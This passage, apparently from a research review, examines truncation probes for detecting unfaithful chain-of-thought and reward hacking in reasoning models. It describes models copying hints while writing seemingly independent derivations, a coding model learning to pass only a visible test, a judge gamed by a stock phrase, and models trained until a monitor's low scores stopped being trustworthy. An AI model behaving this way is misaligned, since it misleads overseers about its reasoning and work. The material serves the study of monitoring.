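Whether these four runs count as misses depends on what the probe is for. The labels record whether the prompt contained a hint, but in these runs the model ended on a different answer, so it evidently did not just copy the hint. Overlooking them would not matter to an auditor looking for shortcuts that worked, but an auditor who wanted to know which prompts had leaked answers would miss four cases out of 50.

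The result held when Shen and colleagues varied the 0.8 threshold, but this check is limited because five samples allow only six values of c(t), so every threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8 is the same test. A second study also suggests that the exact threshold matters little. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning of three larger models after every sentence and compared each forced answer with the answer after the full CoT, much as Shen and colleagues did. They also recorded the probability the model gave to its answer at each cut. In gpt-oss-20b's work on competition maths, the largest single jump in that probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. If the probability rises from near its lowest value to near its highest in one sentence, any threshold in between will give the same latency.

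The sharp jump was measured only on problems that the model could not answer correctly without reasoning, so it may not hold for easier questions.

Shen and colleagues claim that two distributions differ, not that the probe can establish whether a single response took a shortcut. An AUROC of 0.878 means that, given a random shortcut response and a random honest one, the probe ranks them in the wrong order about one time in eight. An AUROC of this size would allow a cut-off that catches roughly 65% of shortcuts and wrongly flags roughly 10% of honest responses. At those rates, if one response in a hundred takes a shortcut, the probe would flag 65 shortcuts and 990 honest responses out of 10,000. It could still be useful for comparing two batches of responses or choosing which ones to read first.

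### The first hypothesis, which failed

Before turning to latency, Shen and colleagues expected honest reasoning to show visible backtracking, in which a model tries an approach, finds a problem and changes course. A model that had the answer from the start would not need to backtrack. But backtracking separated honest from hinted contexts with an AUROC of only 0.520, barely better than chance.

This means that, at least on problems like these, auditors can't tell whether a model was given the answer from whether its reasoning runs smoothly or changes course. In Wang and colleagues' study, the hacking model that copied "24" from a problem ID also wrote a convincing correction along the way. The result also narrows down what the probe is detecting, because the contexts differ in when the model settles on an answer, and the number of times it changes its mind adds almost nothing to that difference.

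The result may partly be due to the choice of problems and model. GSM8K problems are short and fairly easy, and a small model that isn't trained for long reasoning may not backtrack much. On harder problems from competition maths, Scalena and colleagues found that in a good proportion of gpt-oss-20b's traces, the model was confident of one answer partway through and later replaced it with another. These "mid-guesses" had an average probability of 0.69, and traces that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). When the model attempted the same problem again, it tended to make the same mid-guesses. A backtracking measure based on forced answers might therefore work better on hard problems than on GSM8K, though nobody seems to have tried it with hints.

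A measure based on the wording would probably still be unreliable. Scalena and colleagues found that hedging and rechecking were common after the model had settled on an answer, when they no longer affected it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. Changing 20% of the numbers written after the point of commitment left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to that point and changed 20% of the numbers there, the answer stayed the same in 61%. The comparison makes the later changes look somewhat less harmful, because the model could still read the uncorrupted derivation that came before them. Even so, much of the visible self-doubt seems to have come too late to affect the answer.

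### What later studies add

The June study tested only one model family and did not include any model that had learned to hack through training. Its AUROCs cannot be compared with Wang and colleagues' F1 scores because TRACE was not run on the same responses. No one appears to have repeated the experiment since, but three other groups have tested related measures.

The most direct outside test comes from Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They used reinforcement learning to train Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B model on short Python problems. Each prompt showed one of the tests that the program had to pass, and the reward depended on that test alone. Hidden tests revealed that the model had learned to write programs that only returned the expected output for the visible test.

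Zhou and Tao then took 256 responses from late in training, half of them hacks and half programs that also passed the hidden tests. They cut the reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, forced four answers at each point, and compared them with the model's final program. They used the area under the commitment curve instead of the latency because answers in code were noisy and the curve often went down as well as up. The AUROC was 0.751, with a 95% interval of 0.645 to 0.868. A language model judging the same responses scored 0.505.

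The signal carries over to a trained hacking model and to a different model family, but it is weaker there. Hacks averaged 0.93 on the commitment score and the other programs averaged 0.56, so many of the legitimate programs were also available early.

Even 0.751 may be flattering. Zhou and Tao counted two programs as equal only if their text was identical apart from spacing. A hack that returns a constant is short and easy to reproduce exactly, while a real solution can use different variable names or a different loop and still do the same thing. In the models they trained afterwards, the median program was 9 to 18 tokens long where hacking had taken over and 20 to 31 tokens where it had not. Some honest programs could therefore have scored low because the model phrased them differently each time, even if it had settled on the approach early. Zhou and Tao acknowledge the problem and suggest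 comparing what the programs do when run. (They also found that low scores stopped being trustworthy once they trained models to avoid high ones.)

Shen and colleagues did not compare their score with TRACE, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do so for a different score in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They force an answer after each reasoning step, but instead of sampling answers, they calculate the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and rises as probability spreads across others. They treat low entropy from the start of the CoT as premature commitment.

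They tested three small models on maths and code in three situations: a prompt that attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor, a model trained on data with leaked answers, and a model trained with a faulty checker. They labelled shortcuts much as Wang and colleagues did, except that they removed the hint instead of replacing it with a wrong one. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B:

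| Task and shortcut | TRACE | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, professor's hint | 0.808 | 0.827 |
| Maths, leaked answers in training | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Maths, faulty checker | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.684 |
| Code, leaked answers in training | 0.649 | 0.688 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.714 | 0.730 |

The two are close in maths, and the entropy score is slightly ahead in code, so doing without the reward seems to have made detection little worse here. The results for Qwen2.5-3B would have been the most relevant to Shen and colleagues' work, but they are hard to use because TRACE and another method that Zhang and colleagues tested have the same maths AUROCs, to three decimal places, in all three situations. One set may have been copied into the wrong row.

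The other method, self-consistency, is the closest thing in their study to a self-commitment curve. It samples eight answers at each cut and records the share that agree on the most common one. For Qwen2.5-3B in maths, its AUROC was 0.702 with the professor's hint, 0.923 with leaked answers and 0.941 with the faulty checker. The professor's hint is the situation most like Shen and colleagues' experiment, but 0.702 is well below their 0.878. The problems were harder and the hint was worded differently, but the labels probably also contributed to the gap, since Shen and colleagues' probe only had to tell hinted prompts from unhinted ones.

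Neither measure refers to the model's final answer, which is a disadvantage on problems where the model makes other guesses partway through. A model that is sure of 20 halfway through and later settles on 24 looks committed on both measures. On Shen and colleagues' curve, the early answers of 20 count as misses. Looking only at the first token is also a problem because two different answers can begin with the same token. Scalena and colleagues discarded the traces where this happened, an average of 9%.

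Their results also show why a latency threshold from one model can't be used on another. On ordinary prompts with no hint, Google's gemma-4-26B often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. A cut-off of about 38%, halfway between Shen and colleagues' two medians, would classify gpt-oss-20b's typical trace as honest and flag Gemma's, though neither model had been given anything to copy.

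### The cost in forced answers

At this spacing, a 300-token CoT has ten cuts and needs 50 forced answers, the same number as TRACE with ten cuts. The median hinted latency of 0.032 is about ten tokens into a 300-token CoT, which suggests that Shen and colleagues also cut very near the start. One extra cut there would bring the total to 55.

This is a realistic length for GSM8K. Using the same model and dataset, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, found median lengths of 329 tokens without an answer key and 356 with one. They limited each forced answer to eight tokens, so 50 answers can total 400 tokens, more than the response being checked. Comparing the results with an honest run of the same problem doubles the computation.

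Cutting the CoT at fixed intervals becomes impractical for models that reason at length. A 30,000-token CoT would have 1,000 cuts and need 5,000 forced answers, each with a much longer prefix to process. Shen and colleagues suggest testing a few early prefixes first and adding later ones only if the result is unclear. That should work well for hinted prompts, where the curve is usually high from the start.

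Zhou and Tao's results suggest that very few cuts may be enough. Their version of the full curve took 20 forced answers per response and gave an AUROC of 0.751. A single cut at 25% of the reasoning, with four forced answers, gave 0.732, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Zhang and colleagues' entropy score also takes little compute, because it needs only one set of probabilities at each step and no sampling. On Llama-3.2-3B it took 0.26 seconds per maths problem, compared with 3.93 for TRACE.

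Researchers with access to a model's activations can collect most of the forced answers once, to train a classifier. Scalena and colleagues thought their sentence-by-sentence procedure took too much compute to run on every new response, so they used its results to train a small classifier that uses the activations as the model writes. On competition maths, the classifier detected the point of commitment within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces, but in only 62% of Gemma's.

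## When do the two probes disagree about the same reasoning?

Because the two probes differ only in which forced answers they count as hits, much of their disagreement follows from the definitions alone.

### The two curves side by side

Let â(t) be the answer a model gives when the tester keeps a fraction t of its CoT, and let *a* be the model's own final answer. The verifier-based curve, called r(f) in the account of TRACE, is

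V(t) = the expected verifier score of â(t).

The reward-free curve is

c(t) = the probability that â(t) equals *a*.

Suppose the verifier is an exact match to a single reference answer *y*. It gives 1 for *y* and 0 for anything else, so V(t) is the probability that â(t) equals *y*. If the model's final answer is correct, *a* and *y* are the same, and V(t) = c(t) at every cut. This holds for each forced answer, not just on average, so drawing more samples would never separate the curves. The verifier adds nothing beyond confirming that the final answer is correct. (This is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result.)

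Some published results therefore apply to both probes. Of Shen and colleagues' 100 runs on GSM8K, 86 ended on the correct answer, and a verifier would have produced the same curves in those runs. In the 40 pairs where both runs were correct, mean uncommitted mass reached an AUROC of 0.980, and the average verifier score would have reached the same value. In TRACE's tests with leaked maths answers, Wang and colleagues used only responses that had earned the reward, so matching against the model's own answer would have given the same scores, provided their checker accepted only one answer per problem. The detection threshold could still have differed, because an untrained model gets many problems wrong and the two probes treat wrong answers differently.

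The early commitment ratio in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) belongs to both families of probe. It measures how often the answer was already available after the first step, counting only runs that end correctly. The ratio was below 4% for two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K.

The equality depends on both probes scoring the same forced answers. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), two wordings of the request for an answer produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Two teams using different wordings could easily mistake these different answers for a disagreement between the probes.

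For any verifier that gives 1 or 0, two more facts follow:

- If the final answer passes, every forced answer that matches it passes too, so V(t) is at least as high as c(t). The gap is the probability that a forced answer passes but differs from the final one.
- If the final answer fails, no forced answer can both pass and match it, so V(t) + c(t) is at most 1. The two curves can't both be high at the same cut.

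### One problem, five runs

In an invented problem, Mia picks 3 apples in the morning, 4 at noon and 5 in the evening, and the model must say how many she picks in total. The correct answer is 12. The table gives five invented runs, with one forced answer at each of five cuts. In every run, the answer at 100% is also the model's final answer.

| Run | Forced answers at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Area under V(t) | Area under c(t) |
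|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a correct hint | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Honest and correct | 3, 7, 7, 12, 12 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Follows a wrong hint of 13 | 13, 13, 13, 13, 13 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Exploits a checker that also accepts any negative number | −3, −7, −8, −10, −12 | 0.90 | 0.125 |
| Honest but wrong | 3, 7, 7, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.375 |

Shen, Shang and colleagues used the same five cuts in their study of AI tutors. Each area lies under straight lines joining the points. Because the first cut is at 10%, the largest possible area is 0.90. Hits at the five cuts add 0.075, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125 to the area, so the honest and correct run, with hits at 75% and 100%, scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375.

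A large area is the warning sign for both probes. They agree on the two runs that end on 12. On the wrong hint and the faulty checker, one probe gives the highest possible score and the other gives a lower score than it gives honest work, so an auditor who relied on the second score would rank the shortcut as less suspicious than the honest run.

In general, the tester needs a verifier when many different answers earn the reward, but the model's own answer is the better reference when the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

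### When the shortcut leads to a wrong answer

A model that follows a wrong hint takes its answer from the prompt and writes a derivation around it, which is what an auditor of faithfulness wants to find. It is not reward hacking, because the wrong answer earns no reward. A user's wrong suggestion or a mistake in a retrieved document could cause the same behavior.

The verifier-based score moved in the wrong direction when Shen, Shang and colleagues gave their tutor a wrong answer key. The median area fell from 0.375 with no key to 0.125 with the wrong key, although 272 of the 387 incorrect final answers repeated the key.

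A model can also repeat a wrong hint without following it. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) inserted a sentence into a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's reasoning at 90 points where it already had the correct answer to a maths problem. The sentence claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer. The model gave that wrong answer 64.4% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but when allowed to continue, it ended on the wrong answer only 5.0% of the time and on the correct one 93.6% of the time.

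This is a good reason to use the final answer as the reference, instead of checking whether the forced answers agree with each other or with the hint. In most of these runs, c(t) would dip after the insertion and recover, which is the right description of a model that was briefly thrown off. (V(t) would do the same, since the final answer was usually correct.)

### When many answers earn the reward

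The negative-number run shows the opposite weakness. What the model settled on early was a strategy, and c(t) can only register an answer.

Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing the "same answer" test of Lanham and colleagues with expected reward.

Whether a loophole in the checker defeats the reward-free probe depends on whether the model varies its answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a language-model judge that stock openings could fool. After a model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". If a model wrote out reasoning and then gave that phrase as its answer every time, both curves would be high from the start. But in practice, outputs like these contain little reasoning to cut.

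### Honest mistakes

The honest but wrong run scores 0 with a verifier because V(t) depends on both when the model reached its answer and whether that answer was right, so average scores change with accuracy. Suppose a model gets 40% of its problems right, always with the same timing as the honest run in the table. Its average area is 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. If training raises its accuracy to 80% and nothing else changes, the average doubles to 0.30, though the model uses as much of its reasoning as before. The area under c(t) stays at 0.375. A threshold based on the average score before training will therefore be too low unless the average includes only correct responses.

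For real mistakes, the reward-free curve can be related to correctness even though it is computed without it. In Shen and colleagues' honest runs, the median latency was similar for the ten wrong answers (0.749) and the 40 correct ones (0.727), but the model wavered more on the wrong answers, with a mean uncommitted mass of 0.760 against 0.625. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) similarly reports that a model restarted from a partial CoT is more likely to reproduce its original answer if that answer was correct.

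The two probes can disagree when a model settles on a wrong answer early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked how a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model scored the options in multiple-choice questions as it reasoned. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead. A reward-free probe could flag many of these errors as shortcuts, while a verifier would give them little or no reward.

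A model can also do the reverse, reaching the correct answer and then losing it. If Mia's forced answers were 3, 12, 12, 10 and 10, the area would be 0.45 under V(t) and 0.375 under c(t). These areas are close even though no forced answer counts as a hit on both curves, so anyone comparing the probes should look at the curves as well as the areas. Losing a correct answer seems to be rare on ordinary maths problems. Zhou and colleagues found it in 100 of 2,936 chains (3.4%), and ten problems accounted for 40% of those cases.

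The disagreement may be more common when the prompt contains the answer. When Shen, Shang and colleagues' prompt included a correct answer key, 80 of 1,000 explanations gave the correct answer when cut at 10% and a wrong one at 100%. Something similar could explain the four hinted runs in Shen and colleagues' study that ended on a wrong answer. Their median uncommitted mass was 0.950, well above the 0.760 for honest mistakes, so the forced answers hardly ever matched the final one. This could be ordinary uncertainty, but it would also happen if the model kept repeating the hint when forced to answer early and then made a mistake in its full reasoning. Scoring the forced answers with a verifier would show which happened, since V(t) would be high if the model was repeating the hint and probably low if it was uncertain.

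### What verifier errors do to the curve

So far the verifier has been either perfect or faulty in a way the model exploits. Most errors are more mundane. A false pass accepts a wrong answer and a false failure rejects a correct one. If p is the false-pass rate, q is the false-failure rate, and errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, Gupta and Joshi's formula for the expected reward gives, at each cut,

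observed V(t) = p + (1 − p − q) × true V(t).

False passes raise the whole curve, and both false passes and false failures flatten it. This table applies the formula to three of Mia's runs. The 14% false-failure rate is realistic for a rule-based maths checker, as shown below, but the rates in the last column are invented.

| Run | Perfect verifier | 14% false failures | 30% false passes, 10% false failures |
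|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a correct hint | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Honest and correct | 0.375 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Follows a wrong hint | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The gap between copying and honest work shrinks from 0.525 to about 0.45 with the first checker and to about 0.32 with the second. None of these errors affects c(t).

The more common error depends on the type of verifier. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based maths checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and about 22% on a harder dataset. For example, they can fail to recognise that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes". Language-model judges tend instead to accept wrong answers. On 500 maths problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025),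 a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Unit tests for code also accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests for one benchmark accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of those samples were wrong on inspection.

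The formula assumes random errors, but a rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time it is given the same answer. In one of those 52 false failures, the reference was 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672, which is the same number. A model that worked this out honestly and always wrote decimals would score 0 at every cut, while a model that copied a leaked answer would probably copy the fraction and pass. This kind of error penalises honest work more than copying, so it could make the probe look better at telling them apart than it is.

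A checker that consistently passes wrong answers can hide the difference between a right and a wrong hint. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. If Mia had picked 12,000 apples and the hint said 12,001, this checker would give an area of 0.90 to the run that followed the wrong hint.

The reference answer can be wrong. The two curves are still equal if the model's final answer matches the reference, so a model that copies a mistaken answer key scores 0.90 on both probes when the verifier uses the same key. A model that solves the problem correctly scores 0 on the verifier-based probe, while the reward-free probe scores it as usual against its own answer.

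### Tasks with no reference answer

Developers increasingly train models on tasks without a reference answer. One method samples several answers to each problem and treats the most common one as the reference. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority. For a response that ends on the majority answer, V(t) and c(t) are again identical, so a verifier-based probe would measure the same thing as a reward-free probe and could not tell a shared mistake from a correct answer.

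A judge can also score answers without a reference, but its errors can change as the model it judges improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. By the formula above, a run with no correct forced answers would score about 0.29 with the weak model and 0.75 with the strong one. That difference is as large as the rise one would expect from a model that had learned to hack. The comparison is rough because the rejection rates come from complete responses, not forced answers, but it suggests that a threshold set before training could become outdated.

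A reward-free probe avoids this problem because it needs no judgement of quality, though it does need a way to decide whether two answers are the same.

### Deciding that two answers are the same

Whole numbers are easy to compare, but other short answers need to be standardized first. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) also compared forced answers with a model's final answer, and converted each one to a standard form in which 0.5 equals 1/2 and "B" equals the text of option B. Without this step, a model that switched from a fraction to a decimal would seem to have changed its answer.

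Programs are much harder to compare, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) notes that this follows from a theorem Rice proved in 1953. The usual substitute is to run both programs on the same inputs. If they differ on a share d of possible inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − d)^m, according to *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025). For programs that differ on 10% of inputs, six random tests would miss the difference 53% of the time, and 50 would miss it about 0.5% of the time.

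This approach needs test inputs but not the correct outputs, so it is still reward-free. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses it to estimate how often two programs sampled for the same task disagree. A commitment curve for code could compare each forced program with the model's final one in the same way.

The choice of inputs for comparing programs matters a great deal. If the final program passes every unit test and the tester compares programs on those same test inputs, then matching the final program means passing every test, so c(t) equals V(t). The derivation for exact answers therefore extends to code, as long as each test has one acceptable output and both probes score it the same way. A weak set of tests would then make both probes' results misleading. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, comparing programs on the one visible test would treat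 a hack and a real solution as the same answer. Comparing their text, as Zhou and Tao did, can treat programs that behave identically as different answers.

A language model can also judge whether two programs are equivalent. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), more than 93% of the groups formed by such a judge contained only programs that gave the same results when run. That figure doesn't measure how often the judge split equivalent programs into different groups, which would lower c(t) and make a committed model look undecided. Tests are also an imperfect standard for checking a judge. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and Mao (2026) found differences in behaviour that unit tests had missed, as well as errors in the labels of an equivalence benchmark. Their system can return "unclear", which could count as a missing value in a commitment curve instead of a forced yes or no.

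Free-text answers can't be checked by running them, as programs can. Two pieces of advice can recommend the same thing in different words, or share most of their wording and differ on the point that matters. A tester would have to rely on a judge to decide whether answers match, and a judge that too readily calls answers the same would raise c(t) at every cut and make honest responses look committed from the start. The errors follow the same formula as before, with false matches and missed matches in place of false passes and false failures. Removing the verifier therefore helps little on these tasks unless judging sameness is easier than judging quality. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhou and Tao tested answers of this kind.

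## What does an early answer show when the hint is still in the prompt?

Suppose someone adds "Hint: the answer is 6" to the problem about Beth's cookies and replaces the model's reasoning with the opening lines of a bread recipe. If the model has to answer immediately, it can still reply 6, because the 6 is in the prompt. A truncation probe would record an early answer even though the truncated text was unrelated to the problem.

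When a probe forces an early answer with the hint still in the prompt, the answer could come from the written prefix or straight from the prompt, and the curve looks the same either way. Both of the main probes have this confound when the loophole is in the prompt. Shen and colleagues keep their hint deliberately, and say they are measuring early commitment when a shortcut is available, "not whether the CoT prefix alone contains the answer". In at least half of their hinted runs, every forced answer at every cut matched the final one, so the curve starts at its maximum and stays there, and can't show whether the written reasoning contributed anything.

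With a loophole in the reward, the prompt contains no leaked answer for the model to copy. If a model trained on the negative-number loophole gives a negative answer early, the habit must therefore come from training.

When the loophole is in the prompt, the remedy is to delete the hint, leave the written prefix unchanged, and force the answers again. This is called hint-masked probing, whereas TRACE and self-commitment latency use hint-visible probing.

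### A tutor with an answer key

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), the four researchers who proposed self-commitment latency, also ran a larger experiment that kept the hint in the prompt. In *Detecting Answer-Driven Reasoning in LLM-Based Educational Tutors via Truncated Chain-of-Thought Auditing*, Qwen2.5-3B acted as a maths tutor and explained each of 1,000 GSM8K problems three times: once with only the question, once with a teacher's note giving the correct answer, and once with a note giving a wrong answer (always the correct answer plus one). The prompts with a note told the model to treat it as private and to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem.

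In one problem, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen for every hour she spends outside. She will be outside for 4 hours a day for 8 days, and a bottle holds 8 ounces. She needs 32 ounces, which is 4 bottles. These are the forced answers at each cut, with the area under the verifier's curve:

| Prompt | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | No answer | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.125 |
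| Correct key (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.900 |
| Wrong key (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first two explanations both ended on 4 and looked like step-by-step derivations. But with the key in the prompt, the model could give the answer from the first cut onwards.

Across the whole set, the median area also rose, from 0.375 with the question alone to the maximum of 0.900 with the correct key. At the 10% cut, the model answered 997 problems correctly with the key and 113 without it.

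Shen, Shang and colleagues checked whether the probe was only detecting which explanations would end in the correct answer. The model answered 746 problems correctly both with and without the key, and the area was larger with the key in 697 of them. They concluded that a correct explanation can "conceal answer-driven generation", and that the probe measures when the answer becomes available within the explanation.

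The check was sensible but did not address the confound, because the key was still in the prompt for every forced answer in the answer-key condition. The model could have read the answer from the note each time. The study also covers only one small model and one dataset of short problems, with one forced answer at each cut.

### The same text without the key

A tester could separate the note's effect from the text's by taking the explanations that the model wrote with the correct key, removing the key from the prompt, and forcing answers from the same prefixes. This test is a masked replay, a form of hint-masked probing.

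In the sunscreen problem, this would mean removing the note that gives the answer as 4, then showing the model the question and the first tenth of the explanation it wrote when the note was in the prompt. If that opening reveals the answer, the model should still answer 4. If it doesn't, the forced answers should look more like those in the first row of the table.

Two differences would then show where an early answer came from. The context difference compares the same text with the key visible and with the key removed, so it measures what the prompt contributes. The prefix difference removes the key from the prompt and compares text written with it to text written without it, so it measures what the text contributes. In symbols, if A(text, prompt) is the area for a given text and prompt, K means "with the key" and Q means "question only",

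context difference = A(K, K) − A(K, Q)

prefix difference = A(K, Q) − A(Q, Q).

The contributions of the prompt and the text add up to the full gap between the answer-key and question-only conditions, which is 0.900 − 0.125 = 0.775 for the sunscreen problem. All of that gap would come from the prompt if the replayed explanation led to 4 only at the last cut, and all of it would come from the text if the explanation led to 4 at every cut. The median gap across the whole set was 0.525, but scores taken with the key visible can't show how much of it comes from each source.

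The model might ignore the replayed text because it would not have written it without the key. If so, its forced answers at the last cut, with the whole explanation in view, would be no more accurate than its answers with none of it.

A prefix difference of zero would show only that the early text did not reveal that the model already had the answer. The explanations could still be unfaithful, because the answer may have influenced every line even as the model followed the prompt's instruction to write as if it didn't have it.

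### When the key is wrong

A key can be readable without affecting the final answer, and the wrong key tests for an effect better than the correct one. With the question alone, the model got 78.2% of the problems right. The correct key raised this to 89.1%. The wrong key lowered it to 61.3%, and most of the incorrect answers repeated the value in the note. The note clearly influenced many of the full explanations as well as the forced answers, but the verifier-based score did not reflect this because copying a wrong answer gets no credit.

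The model also reached the correct answer in 613 problems despite the wrong key. One of them asks how many checks someone writes in a year, and the answer is 52. Given a key of 53, the model repeated the key when forced to answer at each of the first four cuts, but answered 52 after the full explanation, which also ended on 52.

When the note gave the correct key, the forced answer to the same problem was 52 at every cut. The model may have copied its final answer from the note, or it may have worked the answer out, as it did when the note was wrong. A curve measured with the hint visible would look the same in either case, because both give a perfect score.

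The correct key led to a different kind of false alarm. In 109 problems, the model had the correct key but still ended on a wrong answer, so it had not simply copied the key. In 107 of them, the area was still larger than with the question alone. In one of these problems, someone buys 16 glasses at $5 each, and every second glass costs 60% of the price. The total is $64, and the model gave 64 when its explanation was cut off at 10, 25, 50 and 75%. But the full explanation treated the discount as applying to every third glass and ended on 58.

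That run scores 0.775 on the verifier-based probe, close to the maximum. A reward-free probe would compare the forced answers with 58, find a match only at the end, and give an area of about 0.125. The lower value better describes a response whose answer came from its own faulty working.

### Having the answer, using it and revealing it

Three claims about the tutor are easy to run together, and each needs its own test.

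| Claim | Test | Result for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its prompt together have the answer | Force an early answer with the key visible | 997 of 1,000 correct at the 10% cut |
| The key changes the output | Compare full responses with no key, the correct key and a wrong key | 78.2%, 89.1% and 61.3% correct |
| The text reveals the answer early | Remove the key and force answers from the same text | Scores with the key visible can't show this |

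A probe that leaves the hint visible tests only whether the answer is available from the model and its prompt together. Temporal faithfulness, as Parekh and Goyal define it, depends on when the answer can be recovered from what the model has already written. The difference hardly matters for an honest prompt, which contains nothing besides the question that would give the answer. For a hinted prompt, the probe has to remove the hint before its result is evidence about what the model wrote.

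### What carries over to self-commitment latency

The tutor experiment used a verifier, but part of it applies to self-commitment latency, because both probes give forced answers the same score whenever the final answer is correct.

For the 746 tutor problems with two correct answers, a reward-free probe would have produced the same curves as the verifier-based probe from the same forced answers. The two probes would also agree on a masked replay of those explanations, whatever the result. Both claims are inferred from the definitions rather than measured.

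These problems also amount to a larger version of the original experiment. With the key visible, the area separated answer-key from question-only explanations with an AUROC of 0.966, close to the 0.980 for mean uncommitted mass in Shen and colleagues' 40 correct pairs. Both studies used the same compressed model and dataset, and both left the answer in the prompt. In the typical hinted run of the 50-problem experiment, the model committed to an answer before it could have worked much out, so it was probably reading the hint from the prompt each time it had to answer.

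If so, deleting the hint should raise the median latency of the hinted runs from 0.032 towards the 0.727 of the honest runs. This prediction could fail if the model's text reveals the answer early. The tutor had instructions to write as if it were deriving the answer, while Shen and colleagues only added a hint. Without such instructions, a model might state the hinted answer in its first sentence and then justify it, and the curve would stay high after the hint was deleted. This would be easy to check with 50 problems and a model that runs on a laptop.

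The inference doesn't extend to wrong answers. If the model follows a wrong hint, its final answer differs from the reference, so a masked replay scored against the reference can't show how early the text leads to the model's answer.

### Text that carries a hint's influence

In an earlier experiment with wrong hints, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did remove the hint, and they found that some of its influence passes into the text. In *Thought Branches*, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with and without a remark suggesting a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They sampled 100 answers per question in each condition and kept 40 questions where the remark made the suggested option at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one CoT that ended on that option without mentioning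 the professor.

Macar and colleagues then moved these CoTs to a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. After each addition, they had the model continue reasoning and answer 100 times. The more of the CoT the model saw, the more often it chose the wrong option. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions about what to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", a common sign that a model is about to recheck its work, appeared 30% less often with the hint.

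A correct answer key might leave a fainter trace than a wrong hint, because correct arithmetic already leads to the same answer. To reach a wrong hint's answer, the derivation has to depart from correct reasoning somewhere, and a second reader can follow that departure. Macar and colleagues also selected CoTs where the hint had worked, so their result shows that a hint's influence can pass into the text, but not how often it does.

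Forcing an immediate answer shows whether the answer can already be recovered from the text. The text can push the model in a certain direction well before then, which letting the model continue can reveal. A masked replay that forces answers could therefore miss an influence that one with continuation would find.

*Thought Branches* also warns that an experimenter who inserts text from elsewhere into a CoT can underestimate how much the text matters. In tests where a model could choose to blackmail someone, inserting a sentence that was handwritten or taken from another context usually had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. This is less of a concern for a masked replay, which moves a whole prefix from the same model and question, and in this case the method was sensitive enough to detect the professor's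 influence.

### Auditing a system that really has the key

There is a good argument for leaving the hint in place. A deployed tutor may have the answer key in its prompt whenever a student uses it, and the operator wants to know how the tutor behaves with the key there. Shen, Shang and colleagues suggest comparing the tutor's curves with those from a version without the key, and flagging unusually early answers so that someone can review the explanation, rewrite the prompt or filter the documents the tutor retrieves.

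Hint-visible probing suits this purpose best when the operator doesn't know whether an answer has leaked. A tutor that searches a library of teaching material might retrieve a worked solution without anyone noticing, and a sudden rise in early correct answers would be a sign of it. The probe is less useful when the operator put the answer key in the prompt, because it then gives most responses the same score (884 of the 1,000 answer-key explanations passed at all five cuts) and can't identify which ones relied on the key.

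Forcing the model to answer once, before it writes any reasoning, should also detect a leak that is easy to read, with a fraction of the compute. If the model already gives its final answer at that point, truncating the reasoning at later points with the hint still visible can't show how much the reasoning contributes.

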